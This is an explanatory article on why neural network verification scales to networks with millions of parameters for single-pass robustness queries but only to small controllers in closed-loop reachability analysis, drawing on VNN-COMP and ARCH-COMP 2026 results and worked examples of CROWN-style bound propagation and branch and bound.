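# Why open-loop network verification scales far beyond closed-loop controller verification

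## What is proved about a network alone, and about a network in a feedback loop?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. It aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. Testing can't do this, because even a modest set, such as all the images that differ slightly from one photograph, contains far too many inputs to try. This matters because a change to an image that people can hardly see may cause a well-trained classifier to mislabel it, and engineers now want to use networks to control cars, aircraft and drones.

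Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, divide the field into two problems. Open-loop verification means proving that every input in a given set produces an allowed output in one pass through the network. In closed-loop verification, the network is a controller that repeatedly reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and computes the control input that steers it, and the proof is about the plant's trajectories. Open-loop verification has advanced much further. In 2026 its tools worked on benchmarks with up to 138 million parameters, while the closed-loop benchmarks used controllers with at most a thousand neurons.

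Both figures come from yearly competitions. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020, covers the open-loop problem. Participants propose the networks and properties. The organisers then run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost and score its verdicts (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS) category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, covers the closed-loop problem. In the category's eighth edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, and the results were not ranked (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

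### One pass through a network

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. If zᵢ₋₁ is the incoming vector, Wᵢ the weights and bᵢ the biases, layer i computes

zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where ReLU(s) = max(0, s), the rectified linear unit, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others alone. Each entry of zᵢ is one neuron. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Controllers often use smooth functions such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent instead, but most of the theory is easiest to see with ReLUs, because a ReLU network is linear wherever every neuron stays on one side of zero. The whole chain is a function N that turns an input x into an output N(x).

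An open-loop query consists of the network N, an input set X and a set Y of allowed outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the claim to prove in this form:

for all x in X, N(x) lies in Y.

The robustness of an image classifier is one example. Let x₀ be a photograph and ε a small number. X contains every image within distance ε of x₀. Distance is commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel value, which makes X a box with sides of length 2ε. The classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score, so Y contains the outputs in which the correct label outscores all the others. A proof shows that every image in the box gets the correct label. It covers only that photograph and that ε, so another photograph needs a new query.

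Even this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly for every network. One VNN-COMP benchmark shows why. It consists of ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, each encoding a logical formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables, so that an input violating the property exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A tool that settled all such queries quickly would therefore solve all such formulas quickly.

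### A network in a loop with a plant

The survey by Liu and colleagues leaves closed-loop safety out of its scope, and it was not unusual in that. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, remarked that much of the recent work had studied networks in isolation. The loop adds a second object, the plant, with equations of motion

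x′ = f(x, u)

where x is now the state of the plant, x′ its rate of change and u the control input. A digital controller does not adjust u continuously. It works in control steps of fixed length δ, an arrangement that *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) calls time-triggered. At the start of each step the controller reads the state and runs the network once, and it then holds u at the result until the next step begins:

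u(t) = N(x(kδ)) for kδ ≤ t < (k+1)δ.

The tools have to model this scheme, called sample-and-hold control, and it can change the result. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, the controller must keep an inverted pendulum's angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s after the start, with a control step of 0.05 s. Three tools proved that it does. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that adjusts its output continuously, and under that assumption it found a starting point from which the same controller misses the range. These results don't conflict, because they concern different systems.

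The adaptive cruise control benchmark shows what a closed-loop proof involves. Two cars drive one behind the other, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons drives the rear one. The lead car, travelling at a speed between 32 and 32.2, suddenly brakes. The rear car starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2, with a gap of 79 to 100 between them. The network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it returns an acceleration command u. That command does not move the car directly. The car's acceleration a follows it with a lag,

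a′ = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v²

where v is the car's speed, so the command alters the acceleration, which alters the speed, which alters the gap. The property to prove is that for 5 s the gap never falls below 10 + 1.4v, which at the start is about 52. With a control step of 0.1 s, the network runs 50 times.

The first of those 50 runs looks like an ordinary open-loop query. Its input set is known, with a gap of 79 to 100, a speed of 30 to 30.2, and a speed difference of 1.8 to 2.2. However, it has no fixed set Y, because an acceleration command is neither right nor wrong until the plant has responded to it. The tool therefore computes the range of possible commands, and from it the set of states the cars may be in 0.1 s later. That set becomes the input set X for the second run, and the tool has to compute X for each later run from the run before it in the same way.

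The reachable set Rₖ is the set of all states the system can be in after k control steps, starting from any allowed initial state. R₀ is the initial set itself, and Rₖ₊₁ follows from Rₖ by one run of the network and one step of the plant. Everett and colleagues use these sets to define the two standard kinds of property over a horizon of K control steps:

- Safety, or avoid: for every k from 0 to K, Rₖ has no state in common with the forbidden set Aₖ. In the cruise control benchmark the forbidden states are those with too small a gap.
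- Reach: R_K lies entirely inside a goal set G. A benchmark with a simple car-like robot, the unicycle, is of this kind: from every initial state the robot has to arrive in a small region around the origin within 10 s.

Many benchmarks combine the two, for example by requiring a robot to get past an obstacle and end at a goal. Everett and colleagues work with a plant that moves in discrete steps. When the plant moves continuously, as in most of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, a safety proof also has to cover the time between control steps.

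A closed-loop property depends on both the network and the plant. The VerticalCAS benchmark, for example, uses nine networks that advise a pilot every second to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Several accelerations comply with most advisories, and the pilot may choose any of them. For an aircraft that starts descending at 22.5 feet per second, two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved that it keeps clear of the other aircraft if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Both found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one. The networks and the initial states are the same in both cases, so no open-loop property of the networks can determine by itself whether the aircraft stay clear of each other.

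### What the verdicts mean

A verification tool has three possible answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. A tool is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it always decides the property given enough time, which excludes both "unknown" and a false "violated". Most tools give up completeness for speed by over-approximating, which means computing a set or a bound that contains every true value and usually some impossible ones.

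A two-neuron network shows the effect. Let N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value of x, and let x range from −1 to 1. The true outputs range from 0 to 1. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A tool that bounds each neuron separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds their sum between 0 and 2 and returns "unknown". The sum can't reach 2 because the two neurons are never positive together, but the separate bounds don't capture this. If the tool splits the input range at zero and bounds each half separately, one neuron is always zero in each half, so the upper bound drops to 1 and the proof succeeds.

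The same logic applies to the feedback loop. Everett and colleagues call its exact reachable sets computationally intractable, so a tool computes larger sets that contain them. If the larger sets avoid every forbidden state and end inside the goal, the true sets do too, and the proof is valid. If a larger set touches a forbidden state, that doesn't prove a violation, because the plant may never be able to reach that state. To prove a violation, a tool needs an actual trajectory that breaks the rule. Because ordinary numerical simulation is inexact, CORA and JuliaReach, another of the four tools, enclose that trajectory in a rigorously computed set before they report it.

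So an "unknown" result depends on the tool's precision as much as on the system. In the 2026 results, JuliaReach could not prove that a quadrotor settles at its target altitude, although simulations suggested that it does. It succeeded only with an initial range of positions and velocities a hundredth as wide. CORA proved the full property in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach proved it in just under an hour after dividing the initial set into 1,024 pieces. On one version of a double-pendulum benchmark, CORA answered "unknown", while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both found a proof. An unsafe system can also produce an "unknown" result. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats falsification, the search for a counterexample, as a separate and weaker method, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the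 system is safe.

A query also stays undecided if the verifier runs out of time. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP 2026, combines fast over-approximation with a search that splits hard cases. A benchmark proposer ran it on 60,000 robustness queries about image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and 2,994 queries timed out.

VNN-COMP's scoring reflects the field's view that a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150. Even a tool based on a sound method can give wrong answers because of bugs or rounding errors. In the 2026 regular track, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result on the list of incorrect answers, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. That list overstates the number of false proofs because it also includes violations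 reported without a valid counterexample. The tool with the most cases, 955, was an early prototype whose developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug.

### What "large" can mean

People often describe the size of a verification problem with a single number, usually the network's parameter count, which includes all weights and biases. The number of weights between two fully connected layers is the product of the layers' widths, so as layers widen, the parameter count grows much faster than the neuron count. The networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a long-standing VNN-COMP benchmark, have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The cruise controller has 100 neurons, which works out to about 1,800 parameters. A figure of 138 million parameters therefore can't be compared directly with a figure of a thousand neurons.

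How hard a proof is for a ReLU network depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on either count. A neuron is unstable if its input can be negative or positive over the set considered, so the tool has to approximate or split it. Kochdumper and colleagues note that an exact computation may have to split the set at each such neuron, which in the worst case yields 2ᵛ pieces for v neurons. A neuron whose input stays on one side of zero needs no approximation or splitting, because the ReLU is exactly linear there. Instability depends on the input set as well as on the weights. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are unstable for x between −1 and 1, and neither is for x between 0 and 1. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network into one that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to prove.

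The input set has two measures that are easy to confuse. Input dimension is the number of values the network receives, and width is how far each value may vary. VGGNet16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes 150,528 inputs, but the queries about it range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The networks in the cersyve benchmark, which concerns safety certificates for controllers, have only two to six inputs, but the property must hold over the entire bounded state space.

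The loop adds two more measures, the state dimension and the number of control steps. The state dimension is the number of variables in the plant's equations, which need not match the network's input dimension. The two cars have six state variables (a position, a speed and an acceleration each), while the network has five inputs, two of which are constants. The quadrotor and a model airplane have twelve state variables each, the most in the ARCH-COMP set. The number of control steps, or horizon, depends on both the controller's clock rate and the duration of the manoeuvre. CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 s and the property extends to 10 s, which makes 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail on CartPole because of this high frequency. Only CORA reported a proof, for an initial set cut to 40%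 of its width in each dimension.

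## How large are the networks verified in each case?

The organisers list a network's size whether or not any tool solved a query about it, so the two maximum sizes given above, 138 million parameters and a thousand neurons, don't show what the tools proved. The table below gives network sizes with the results. The open-loop results are those of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, and the closed-loop results combine all four ARCH-COMP tools. A query is "decided" if the tool either proved the property or found a valid counterexample, and "open" otherwise.

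| Problem | Benchmark | Parameters per network | Network inputs | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 queries, at least 1 decided |
| Open-loop | cGAN image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 queries: 8 proved, 12 violated, 1 open |
| Open-loop | TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 queries, at least 82 decided |
| Open-loop | CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 queries: 127 proved, 33 violated, 40 open |
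| Open-loop | CORA classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 queries: 25 proved, 127 violated, 28 open |
| Open-loop | Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 queries, at least 82 decided |
| Closed-loop | Spacecraft docking | 67,586 | 4 | no proof for the full initial set |
| Closed-loop | Quadrotor | 9,347 | 12 | proved by 2 tools |
| Closed-loop | Attitude control | 8,963 | 6 | proved by 3 tools |
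| Closed-loop | Navigation, 2 controllers | 4,610 | 4 | both proved |
| Closed-loop | Unicycle | 3,502 | 4 | proved by 3 tools |
| Closed-loop | VerticalCAS, 9 networks | 1,949 | 3 | 8 cases: 3 proved, 5 violated |
| Closed-loop | Adaptive cruise control | 1,821 | 5 | proved by 4 tools |

Sasaki and colleagues give the controllers' layer widths for most of the benchmarks, and the parameter counts can be calculated from these. A layer with m inputs and n neurons has mn weights and n biases. The quadrotor's network has 12 inputs, three layers of 64 neurons and 3 outputs, so it has 832 + 4,160 + 4,160 + 195 = 9,347 parameters.

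### Listed networks and solved queries

The clearest evidence about networks with millions of parameters comes from the CIFAR-100 benchmark. It uses two residual networks, which are image classifiers in which some connections skip over layers. Each is tested on 100 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. The proposers removed images that plain bound propagation could already verify, so the remaining queries are harder than average. α,β-CROWN verified 127 of the 200 queries, found counterexamples to 33 and left 40 unresolved. Since each network has only 100 queries, at least 27 of the proofs are for the larger one, which has 3.8 million parameters.

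The number of queries proved varies by tool, though. Vibecheck, which came second overall, proved 125 of the CIFAR-100 queries, NeuralSAT proved 104 and PyRAT proved 88. Ladner and colleagues report solved queries for nine tools. CORA, which also competes in ARCH-COMP, entered the benchmark but is not one of them.

The cGAN benchmark's eight networks are much larger, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and their input sets are much smaller. Each network joins an image generator to a second network that estimates distance from the image. The generator takes a distance and four noise values and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. Each property requires the estimate to stay close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The eight proofs may all concern the smaller networks.

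The evidence for VGGNet16 is weaker than the headline figure suggests. A tool's score on each benchmark is its percentage of the best tool's points, so the maximum is 100. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 on the 24 regular-track benchmarks, which include VGGNet16 in the organisers' statistics. It lost only 56 points, and a zero on VGGNet16 would have lost it 100, so it must have decided at least one of the 18 queries. (Another of the organisers' tables puts VGGNet16 in the extended track, but α,β-CROWN scored all 600 points there, so the conclusion is the same.) The total doesn't show how many queries it decided, or whether it did so by proof or by counterexample. The queries also differ enormously in difficulty. A proof that allows only one pixel to change is still a proof about the whole network, but it covers a very small set of images.

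A similar subtraction shows that α,β-CROWN decided at least 282 of the 400 queries on TinyImageNet and the vision transformers. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track and left 209 undecided. Of those, 40 were on CIFAR-100, 28 on the CORA classifiers, 1 on cGAN, and 22 on a new set of deliberately hard queries about certifiably robust classifiers. That leaves at most 118 undecided queries on TinyImageNet and the transformers.

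Vision transformers, which use attention to relate patches of an image, appear only in a reduced form, with two or three layers, three attention heads each, and batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. They label only about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. The queries let every pixel value change by up to 1/255, which is one step on an 8-bit colour scale. Most of the queries that α,β-CROWN decided here are probably proofs, because the proposers had removed nearly all queries for which an attack could find a counterexample.

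### Twelve plants with small controllers

The ARCH-COMP benchmarks include the cruise control, unicycle, VerticalCAS, single and double pendulum, quadrotor, airplane and CartPole systems described above. The other four are TORA, in which a rotating weight must steady a cart on a spring; attitude control of a rigid body; a robot that must drive around an obstacle to reach a goal; and a spacecraft that must approach another without exceeding a speed limit.

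Sasaki and colleagues call the controllers "fairly simple". None has more than five hidden layers. The airplane controller has the most inputs and outputs in total, with 12 inputs and 6 outputs. The 12 benchmarks make 23 instances because several have more than one controller or starting condition. The next table counts the results each tool reported.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Instances reported |
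|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 23 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 22 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Together the tools decided 21 of the 23 instances for the full set of initial states, with 14 proofs and 7 violations, and CROWN-Reach alone decided all 21. The two undecided instances are CartPole and Docking. CORA's fourteenth proof is for CartPole but holds only for a smaller initial set, and JuliaReach proved Docking only after halving the range of initial velocities. The immrax row needs some caution because immrax solves a different problem, in which the controller acts continuously. Its attitude control result is also inconsistent, since the results table lists a violation but the accompanying text reports a proof.

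On these benchmarks, the closed-loop tools solve most of the problems they attempt. Their success rate is about as high as that of α,β-CROWN in VNN-COMP, where it decided 94% of the regular queries, but the networks they attempt are smaller.

### What moved between 2025 and 2026

Neither maximum has grown recently. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 12 benchmarks and gives the same limits of a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Four tools took part in both 2025 and 2026, and each reported the same verdict on every instance in both years. A fifth tool, NNV, reported deciding 15 instances in 2025 and did not return in 2026, but other tools had also decided all 15. The 2025 edition added only one verified instance to the 2024 results on the same benchmarks.

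The tools' speed did change, mostly JuliaReach's. Its developers rewrote the libraries that track the plant's motion, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Proof time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for one double pendulum controller, and from 232 seconds to 66 for TORA's ReLU controller. A few other runs became slower, such as attitude control, which went from 5.7 seconds to 7.2. The rewrite did not let JuliaReach prove anything it had failed to prove the year before.

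On the open-loop side, VGGNet16 has been a benchmark since 2022. The CIFAR-100 set also comes from the 2022 competition, but it keeps only two of its original four networks, both medium-sized. Recent additions have harder queries rather than larger networks. One of them has 60 hard queries about certifiably robust classifiers, of which α,β-CROWN decided 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. The best tools in both years used the same method, combining bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

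### What the ratios measure

VGGNet16 has about 76,000 times as many parameters as the cruise controller, about 14,800 times as many as the quadrotor's controller, and about 2,000 times as many as the docking controller. These ratios are not very informative, because little is certain about VGGNet16 and nobody has proved the docking property for its full initial set.

A fairer comparison uses only networks about which tools have certainly proved something. Of these, the larger CIFAR-100 network has about 400 times as many parameters as the quadrotor's controller. The gap also appears within a single tool. CORA, which handled the quadrotor's controller, also proved 21 robustness queries about the classifiers its own team contributed to VNN-COMP. The smallest of those classifiers has 575,000 parameters, about 60 times as many as the controller.

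Sasaki and colleagues do not give the layer widths of every controller, so one of the others may be larger than the quadrotor's. But a fully connected network within their limits of 1,000 neurons, 12 inputs and 6 outputs has at most about 260,000 parameters, however its layers are arranged. VGGNet16 has about 530 times as many.

All of these ratios overstate the open-loop advantage, for several reasons. The simplest is that the number of parameters grows with the product of adjacent layer widths. CORA's classifiers have seven layers of 250 neurons, or 1,750 in total, while the unicycle's controller has a single layer of 500. The classifiers therefore have 3.5 times as many neurons but 160 to 310 times as many parameters. The neuron ratio is the better guide because the number of unstable neurons governs much of the difficulty of verification.

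Parameter counts can also include weights that have no effect on the output. The networks in TLL Verify Bench, a VNN-COMP benchmark, have up to 67 million parameters and only two inputs. The benchmark's proposer built each one by stacking separate computation paths into a single fully connected network so that more tools could read it, and many of the resulting weights are zero.

The size of the input set also affects how large a network can be verified. The MetaRoom benchmark has classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, but its queries cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Over such small changes, many neurons are likely to stay on one side of zero and add no difficulty to the verification. The closed-loop sets are often wider relative to the plant's range of motion. The docking spacecraft, for instance, may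 start anywhere from 70 to 106 along each axis, moving in either direction.

VNN-COMP also gives as much credit for a counterexample as for a proof, and a tool can find a counterexample without computing any bounds. SobolBox treats a network as a black box, sampling inputs and searching for extreme outputs. It found 10 valid counterexamples in the cGAN benchmark, while α,β-CROWN found 12. Network size slows such a search only because each evaluation takes longer. Of the 152 queries that α,β-CROWN decided about the CORA classifiers, 127 were counterexamples. A statement that open-loop tools "handle" networks of a given size therefore mixes proofs with counterexamples, which are quite different achievements. ARCH-COMP results mix them too, since 7 of the 21 decided instances are violations, but the networks there are small in either case.

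The parameter count also leaves out how often a controller runs. The quadrotor's proof covers 50 control steps, so the tool has to pass a set of states through the network 50 times. Together, the 50 copies would form a network of about 467,000 parameters, with the quadrotor's motion computed between each copy and the next. VGGNet16 is only about 300 times larger than this combined network.

Part of the gap in network size comes from the tasks rather than from verification. VGGNet16 takes 150,528 input values, while no ARCH-COMP controller takes more than 12. A network that controls a plant with a dozen state variables may not need millions of parameters. The competition figures show what participants chose to attempt, but they don't establish where closed-loop tools would fail. Sasaki and colleagues ask for benchmarks with larger networks to drive the next phase of tool development.

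Several VNN-COMP benchmarks use networks as small as the ARCH-COMP controllers. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have about 13,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided all 186 queries about them. At the larger end of this range, ARCH-COMP's docking controller has about 67,600 parameters and VNN-COMP's vision transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000. α,β-CROWN decided at least 82 of the 200 transformer queries within 100 seconds each, although all 3,072 inputs could vary. CORA spent 95 seconds on the docking controller, which has four inputs, and returned "unknown". The organisers attribute this failure to the nonlinear speed limit in the specification, not to the network.

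## How can a single query reach networks with millions of parameters?

Open-loop proofs reach VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. The score totals used above show only that at least one VGGNet16 query was decided, but the per-benchmark results from Ladner and colleagues show that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The ratio to use for comparison with the quadrotor's controller is therefore the 14,800 given above, rather than the more cautious 400.

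α,β-CROWN gets this far without computing the set of outputs that a network can produce. It looks for a simple function of the input that never exceeds the output, and checks that function instead. To set this up, write the property as f(x) > 0 for every x in the input set. For a classifier, f is a margin: the score of the correct label minus the score of one other label. Subtracting two scores is a linear operation, so the tool can fold it into the network's last layer. A classifier with 100 labels has 99 such margins, and the proof needs all of them to be positive. A positive lower bound on f proves the property, and a negative one leaves it undecided.

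### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

A layer's weights and biases are linear, so a linear bound passes through them without error. Stable neurons, whose input stays on one side of zero, add no error either, so only unstable neurons need approximating. An unstable neuron's input s can lie anywhere between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, and no single line can match the neuron's graph over that range because the graph bends at zero.

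The smallest convex region that contains the kinked graph is a triangle with three sides:

ReLU(s) ≥ 0, ReLU(s) ≥ s, ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The upper side joins the two ends of the graph. It lies furthest above the ReLU at s = 0, where the gap is

−lu/(u − l).

The gap is a quarter of the interval's width when the interval from l to u is centred on zero, and it almost disappears when the interval only just crosses zero. With l = −0.01 and u = 1, for example, the gap is about 0.01.

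Older verifiers gave these triangles to a linear programming solver, which finds the lowest output that satisfies all the inequalities together. Such solvers are relatively slow and run poorly on graphics processors (GPUs), as *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains. Bound propagation simplifies the triangle further by keeping the upper side and replacing the two lower sides with a single line through the origin, αs, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Every such line lies on or below the ReLU, so any choice of α gives a valid bound, though some choices give tighter bounds than others.

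### From the output back to the input

CROWN, the method that gave α,β-CROWN part of its name, comes from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each stage it holds a lower bound on f that is linear in the values of one layer, and it rewrites that bound in terms of the layer before:

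1. Substitute the layer's weights and biases, which gives a linear expression in the outputs of the previous layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU with one of its lines. If its coefficient is positive, the lower line keeps the bound valid. If its coefficient is negative, the upper line does.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a vector a and a number b such that f(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the input set. If the set is a box of radius ε around x₀, the minimum of this expression has a closed form:

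a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

The formula adds one term for each input and requires no search over the box, so 150,528 inputs are not in themselves an obstacle.

The lines depend on l and u, so the tool needs both values for every neuron before it can bound the output. It finds them by the same procedure, treating each neuron in turn as the output. A loose bound in an early layer therefore widens the intervals in later layers, which makes more neurons unstable and their gaps larger.

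A network with two neurons shows the whole calculation. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

near the point (1, 0.5), where f = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The aim is to prove that f stays positive when each input may change by up to r.

With r = 0.1, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both neurons are stable, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ throughout the box. The minimum of f is 0.8, and the bound is exact.

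With r = 0.4, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 2.3, but x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 1.3, so the second neuron is unstable. Interval arithmetic, which bounds each neuron separately, gives 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6 and proves nothing. Bound propagation does better. The unstable neuron has a negative coefficient, so it needs the upper line, which has slope 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125 and height 0.24375 at zero. Substituting it gives

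f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8125(x₁ − x₂) − 0.24375 = 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375.

At the centre of the box this expression equals 0.85. The two coefficients add up to 2, so the expression's minimum over the box is 0.85 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.05. This is positive, so the proof succeeds. The true minimum of f is 0.2, which it reaches wherever x₂ = 0.1.

Intervals do so much worse because they record only how large each neuron can be, not which input makes it large. As a result, they don't account for x₁ mostly cancelling between the two neurons. The linear bound keeps the coefficients and subtracts them before taking the minimum.

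Each backward step is a matrix multiplication, so it takes fairly little compute. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. They report that Reluplex, an exact solver, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons and five inputs. But Reluplex finds the smallest change that alters the label, while CROWN finds only a size below which no change can alter it. CROWN also handles sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent networks, using tangents and chords of the curve instead of the sides of the triangle.

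### Optimised slopes

The slope α of the lower line played no part in the example, because the only unstable neuron needed its upper line. In the two-neuron network N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| from the first section, both neurons need lower lines. Let x range from −1 to 2. Substituting the lower lines gives

N(x) ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x.

A common rule sets the slope to 1 if the interval reaches further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. That gives α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and a bound of −1. Any two equal slopes give a bound of 0, the true minimum. The rule picks a sensible slope for each neuron separately, but the best slope for one neuron depends on the slope of the other.

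α-CROWN, the method of Xu and colleagues, treats all the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every intermediate setting gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop as soon as the bound turns positive. If the intervals for the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as linear programming over the triangles. But α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes used to compute those intervals, which shrinks the triangles themselves, and then its bound can be better than the linear program's.

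### Splitting neurons

Increase the radius in the example to 0.45. The input of the unstable neuron now lies between −0.4 and 1.4, and the linear bound falls to −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.1. Better slopes can't help, because the upper line has no free slope. The tool has to split the neuron and consider two cases:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the neuron returns x₁ − x₂, so f = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
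- If x₁ − x₂ < 0, the neuron returns 0, so f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover the whole box, so the property holds. The lower of the two, 0.1, is also the exact minimum.

| Radius r | Interval arithmetic | Linear bound | After one split | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | not needed | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
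| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Repeating this step is called branch and bound. The tool splits a neuron, bounds both cases, discards any case with a positive bound and splits the others again. It stops when no case remains or when it finds a counterexample. It chooses the next neuron with a scoring rule that estimates which split would improve the bound most. The number of cases can still double with each unstable neuron, but discarding a case early avoids all the cases it would have split into.

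A split also adds information that plain bound propagation ignores. In the second case above, the bound of 0.6 comes from the corner (0.55, 0.05), where x₁ − x₂ is positive, so that corner doesn't belong to the case at all. β-CROWN corrects this by adding the constraint to the bound with a multiplier β:

f ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂).

Within this case the added term is never positive, so the inequality holds for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1 the right-hand side becomes 2x₁, and the bound rises from 0.6 to 1.1, the best possible for this case. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) proves the corresponding result for splits in every layer of a deep network. The tool optimises the multipliers the same way it optimises the slopes, without calling a linear programming solver.

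The multipliers also help detect impossible cases. Splitting many neurons can produce combinations of signs that no input satisfies. Xu and colleagues point out that a tool that can't recognise these may never finish, even after trying every split, so theirs calls a linear programming solver where necessary. With multipliers, the bound alone can show that a case is impossible. If r = 0.1 in the example, no input has x₁ − x₂ < 0, and the bound for that case is 1.5 + 0.3β for any β above 1, which grows without limit as β increases.

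Newer versions of α,β-CROWN further reduce the number of cases by adding cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values. Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, also reduces it by removing parts of the input set already proved safe and tightening the intervals of the hidden neurons. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it cut the problem size and total running time by more than half for one family of control problems.

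Branch and bound suits GPUs because all the cases share the same weights and differ only in the lines for the split neurons and the values of α and β. The tool can stack many cases into one batch and bound them all with the same matrix multiplications. Xu and colleagues measured a speed-up of around 30 times over a basic branch-and-bound tool that used linear programming, and of up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of the time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) say in *Closing the Loop* that open-loop tools scale to large networks because of this parallel computation. They say closed-loop tools that encode both plant and network as one mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) do not scale in the same way.

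### What makes a query easy

Large networks often don't need vastly more splits in VNN-COMP's robustness queries, mainly because the input set is small. If they did, fast arithmetic would achieve little. A small change to an image moves the input of each neuron only slightly, so most neurons stay on the same side of zero. In the example, both neurons are stable and the linear bound is exact for every radius up to 0.25. Stable neurons add only to the time each matrix multiplication takes. The results on MetaRoom, with its tiny camera movements, fit this explanation. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 queries and found counterexamples to 6. The explanation probably holds for VGGNet16 too. Three other tools proved at least 15 of its 18 queries, which would be surprising if many neurons were unstable.

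The form of the property also helps. A robustness proof needs only the sign of each margin, so even a loose bound can be enough. At radius 0.4, the linear bound was 0.05 and the true minimum was 0.2. The proof succeeded because the error of 0.15 was smaller than the true minimum. The same bound would be too loose to describe the range of f accurately.

The error also occurs only once. When the bound turns positive, the tool reports a proof and discards the bound, whereas in a feedback loop the next control step would depend on it.

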